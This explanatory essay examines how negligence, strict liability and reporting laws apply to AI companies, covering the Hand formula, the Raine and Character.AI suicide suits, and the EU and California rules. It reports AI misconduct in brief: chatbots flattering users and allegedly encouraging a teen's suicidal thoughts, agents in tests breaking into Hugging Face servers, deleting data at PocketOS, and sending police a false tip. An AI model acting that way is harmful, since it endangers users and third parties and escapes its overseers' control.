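- **Causation.** The customer would not have taken the dose without the chatbot's answer, and illness was a foreseeable kind of result.
- **Damage.** The customer became ill. A customer who spotted the mistake and took the right dose has no claim, however careless the pharmacy was.

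A negligence claim requires damage, so many lapses at AI companies cannot support one. For example, when Google accidentally penalized a model's reasoning, it injured nobody who could sue.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), he wrote that an owner must take a precaution when

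B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in that probability.

Suppose a company could delay a model update by two weeks for more tests, at a cost of $2 million. There is a 4% chance that the update has a fault that would do $200 million of harm to users, and the tests would catch half of such faults. The delay would lower the chance of harm by 2 percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by $4 million (0.02 × $200 million). That is more than the delay costs, so the company should wait, and a court could find it negligent if it does not.

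The answer is less clear when nobody knows the probability. Suppose optimists at the company think the tests would lower the chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points, while pessimists think 5 points. The delay costs $2 million, and it would prevent $400,000 of expected harm on the first estimate and $10 million on the second. If the pessimists have a 10% chance of being right, the average reduction is 0.68 points, worth $1.36 million, and the company may release the update. If they have a 25% chance, the average is 1.4 points, worth $2.8 million, and the company should wait. The company should start waiting once the pessimists' chance of being right exceeds one in six, but no court could measure that chance so precisely.

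The company may do better by first finding out who is right. The table is based on the assumption that the pessimists have a 10% chance of being right and that a two-day, $200,000 study would settle the question.

| Choice | Average cost to the company | Average preventable harm to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0 | $1.36 million | $1.36 million |
| Delay for two weeks | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
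| Study for two days, then delay only if the pessimists are right | $0.4 million | $0.36 million | $0.76 million |

A company can therefore be careless if it fails to investigate a doubt, even when a long delay would have been excessive. One example is OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

Juries seldom do such arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

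### Why AI makes negligence harder to prove

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) looked at people, such as doctors and financial advisers, who use AI to help them make decisions. They already owe a duty of care, so he argues that AI mainly complicates the question of whether they breached it.

People can check AI systems that copy a human skill. If a car's software fails to see a bus, anyone watching can tell. Other systems search for patterns that people cannot see, so a doctor whose software recommends an unusual treatment may be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or a discovery. More care would not help the doctor, and negligence law holds people liable only for harm that more care could have prevented. Selbst concludes that injured people will regularly lose such cases. Courts usually learn what counts as reasonable use of a new technology as it becomes familiar, but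 he thinks corporate secrecy and the speed of AI development may prevent this.

His argument is stronger for individual users than for companies. A doctor may be unable to spot one wrong recommendation, but the developer can measure the error rate over thousands of past cases before selling the software.

Developers may still argue that they could not have foreseen how an AI agent caused an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, rejects this defence when it rests only on the chain of events being new, complex or obscure. Miller and colleagues said much the same about Tay. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, rather than every step that led to it.

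Courts also have no settled standard of care for AI. The FDA's change control plans contain pass marks for updates to a medical device, but courts have nothing similar for a chatbot. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes treating an AI system as negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity.

Suppose people drive 90 million miles and cause 4 injuries per million miles, while AI systems drive 10 million miles and cause 1 per million. The combined rate is 3.7, so a new system that causes 3 injuries per million miles meets a standard set at that rate. If AI systems later drive 90 million miles and people only 10 million, the combined rate falls to 1.3 and the same system fails. The standard rises as AI improves, but it requires reliable injury counts, which exist for driving but not for conversations with a chatbot.

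A company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few other owners supplied radios. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI company negligent for not testing for flattery, even if no other AI company did so.

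Causation is hard to prove because many parties contribute to what an AI system does. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, involved its founder, Cursor, Railway and Anthropic's model. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests dividing such cases by whether the user treated the agent purely as a tool, the two planned together, or the agent drifted on its own. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings would apply to the first category. Contracts can also limit liability. Tschider argues that these limits distance the makers of AI from the harm it causes and make injured people less likely to receive any compensation.

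An injured person also rarely has access to the tests, logs and internal messages that would show what went wrong. Even the developer may not know why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to identify a design that would have prevented it.

Much of the harm from AI is financial, but American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. The break-in at Hugging Face seems a good candidate for such a claim. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

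### Raine v. OpenAI and related cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they claim wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI did nothing when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages, and that the company cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o early. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke the terms of use.

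The allegation about flagged messages, if proven, could be strong evidence of breach, because it concerns specific warnings about one person. OpenAI mainly disputes causation. But a death can have several causes, and under California law the parents generally need to show only that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor. The late April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering cannot have contributed, because Adam died two weeks before it.

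National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' case, in February 2026. The litigation is still at an early stage; in August the judge was appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

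Courts may first have to decide whether product liability law applies to AI. In the United States, strict product liability generally covers products but not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". AI companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, or that they qualify for protection under Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what other people post.

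In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbots after her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue, including the negligence claim. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict.

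Other negligence claims are moving forward. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* while a related state case continues (Daily Journal, 2026). The suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI disputes two of the elements of negligence, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

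Social media cases give plaintiffs some encouragement. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). But those verdicts do not bind the courts that will hear the ChatGPT cases.

### State investigations after the Hugging Face breach

According to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August 2026 to preserve its records of the breach. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the breach until it showed that it could run them safely.

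Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. California opened an investigation in September and issued its own subpoena around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware then opened its own investigation, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

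On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Most of the examples concern harm to ChatGPT users, but the states also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

The states rely mostly on consumer-protection law rather than negligence. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), for instance, cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Under consumer-protection law, the states generally don't have to prove that carelessness injured a particular person. But they do have to show that OpenAI misled or otherwise wronged consumers, and a company could be careless in its private tests without doing that.

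### Strict liability and the 2026 debate

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares this to the law on dangerous animals. In many places, the owner of a tiger is liable for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

Under strict product liability, if a bottle explodes because something went wrong in the factory, the manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness. But when the complaint is about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have made it safer, which is close to the Hand formula for negligence. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide. It would help settle whether a chatbot is a product, but plaintiffs might still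 have to argue about alternative designs.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. It also complains that large developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

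An economic argument also supports strict liability. In the earlier example, two weeks of tests cut the chance of a harmful fault from 4% to 2%. The remaining risk costs users $4 million on average. A company that ran the tests would owe them nothing under negligence law, but would bear that cost under strict liability. If the update would earn only $3 million, the company would then have a reason to drop it or make it safer. Courts would also not need to estimate probabilities that the company understands better than they do.

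Kahn lists three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could restrict open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source objection is serious because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them or control how others use them. The third seems more speculative, but a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to run the service itself.

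One reason strict liability might not work is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and the developer is worth $100 billion, the developer has reason to consider only a fifth of the loss. Smaller firms can run out of money much sooner, and Kahn's newsletter reports that Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that nearly became disasters, so that developers pay for the larger risk while they still can.

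Others think liability could already go too far. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. He also argues that it is too early to rely on existing law while norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum.

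An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability rather than make it strict. A developer that published safety reports would be liable for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would therefore protect these developers from liability for negligence in the most harmful cases. Weil called this approach "pretty indefensible" in Fortune (2026).

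Strict liability makes the most sense for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who had no part in the test and no way to protect themselves. The case for it is weaker when a user could easily have prevented the harm, for example by keeping a backup.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

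Several provisions deal with changes after a sale. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. A maker can usually escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a household robot begins to misjudge distances after such an update and injures someone, the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the original version worked.

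A substantial update can also bring an older product under the new rules. According to the directive's preamble, a product counts as newly released when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. When a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. A company still has a defence if the best scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. It would not cover many of the failures at AI companies, since ordinary tests could have found them.

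Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use for work, so companies such as PocketOS and Hugging Face could not use it to recover their losses. Negligence claims still depend on each country's law, because the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

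### Duties to supervise, monitor and report

Laws that require particular precautions can make negligence easier to prove. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as evidence of negligence or even establishes it. The EU directive similarly presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury that occurred.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust their output too much (automation bias), override them and stop them. Makers must also monitor how their systems perform after sale and report serious incidents. However, the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules that define and govern all high-risk systems, so these duties have no practical effect yet.

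California and New York have passed reporting laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for developers of the most powerful models.

| Duty | Main requirement | In effect on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system | No. It starts in December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
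| AI Act: monitoring after sale | The maker must collect and analyse data on performance | No practical effect until the same dates |
| AI Act: incidents with high-risk systems | The maker must report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions | No practical effect until the same dates |
| AI Act: incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer must report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
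| California's SB 53 | The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer must report within 72 hours | No. It starts on 1 January 2027 |

The American laws could leave out many of the incidents that matter for negligence. SB 53 covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the breach met these conditions. The EU duty may not cover a model that a company only tests internally, because the Act generally excludes research and testing before release.

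Deadlines also do little when staff fail to recognise an incident. SB 53's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect its first warning signs with the attack. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that the company did not tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in old logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

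### Does liability make companies more careful?

No study has measured whether liability makes AI companies more careful, but economists have studied the question in other fields. Kessler and McClellan found in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) that hospital spending on elderly Americans with heart disease was 5–9% lower where states had limited doctors' liability, with no substantial increase in deaths or serious complications. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to order care that did little good. But Zabinski and Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that preventable hospital errors became more common after states limited the damages patients could win.

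Liability can also affect how customers behave. Since 1994, American makers of small aircraft have generally been immune from lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Holding AI companies liable for everything might likewise make some customers less careful with backups and permissions. But a pilot has far more control over a plane than most people have over a chatbot, so the effect would probably be smaller.

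These studies suggest that liability changes behaviour, though not always for the better. It should work best where a company knows which precautions would help and expects to pay damages if it neglects them. This is more likely with a harmful update to a popular chatbot than with a private test that goes wrong, because users can find out that they were hurt and sue.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it later announced parental controls. It is unclear how much, if any, of this work the lawsuit prompted, because OpenAI may have been responding to the publicity or may have planned some of it already.

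Lawsuits could also improve safety by forcing companies to hand over internal records, which would show what staff knew and which precautions they rejected. But the prospect of disclosure could discourage staff from writing down their doubts. A company that wants engineers to report problems early would then have to overcome its lawyers' caution about putting those problems in writing.
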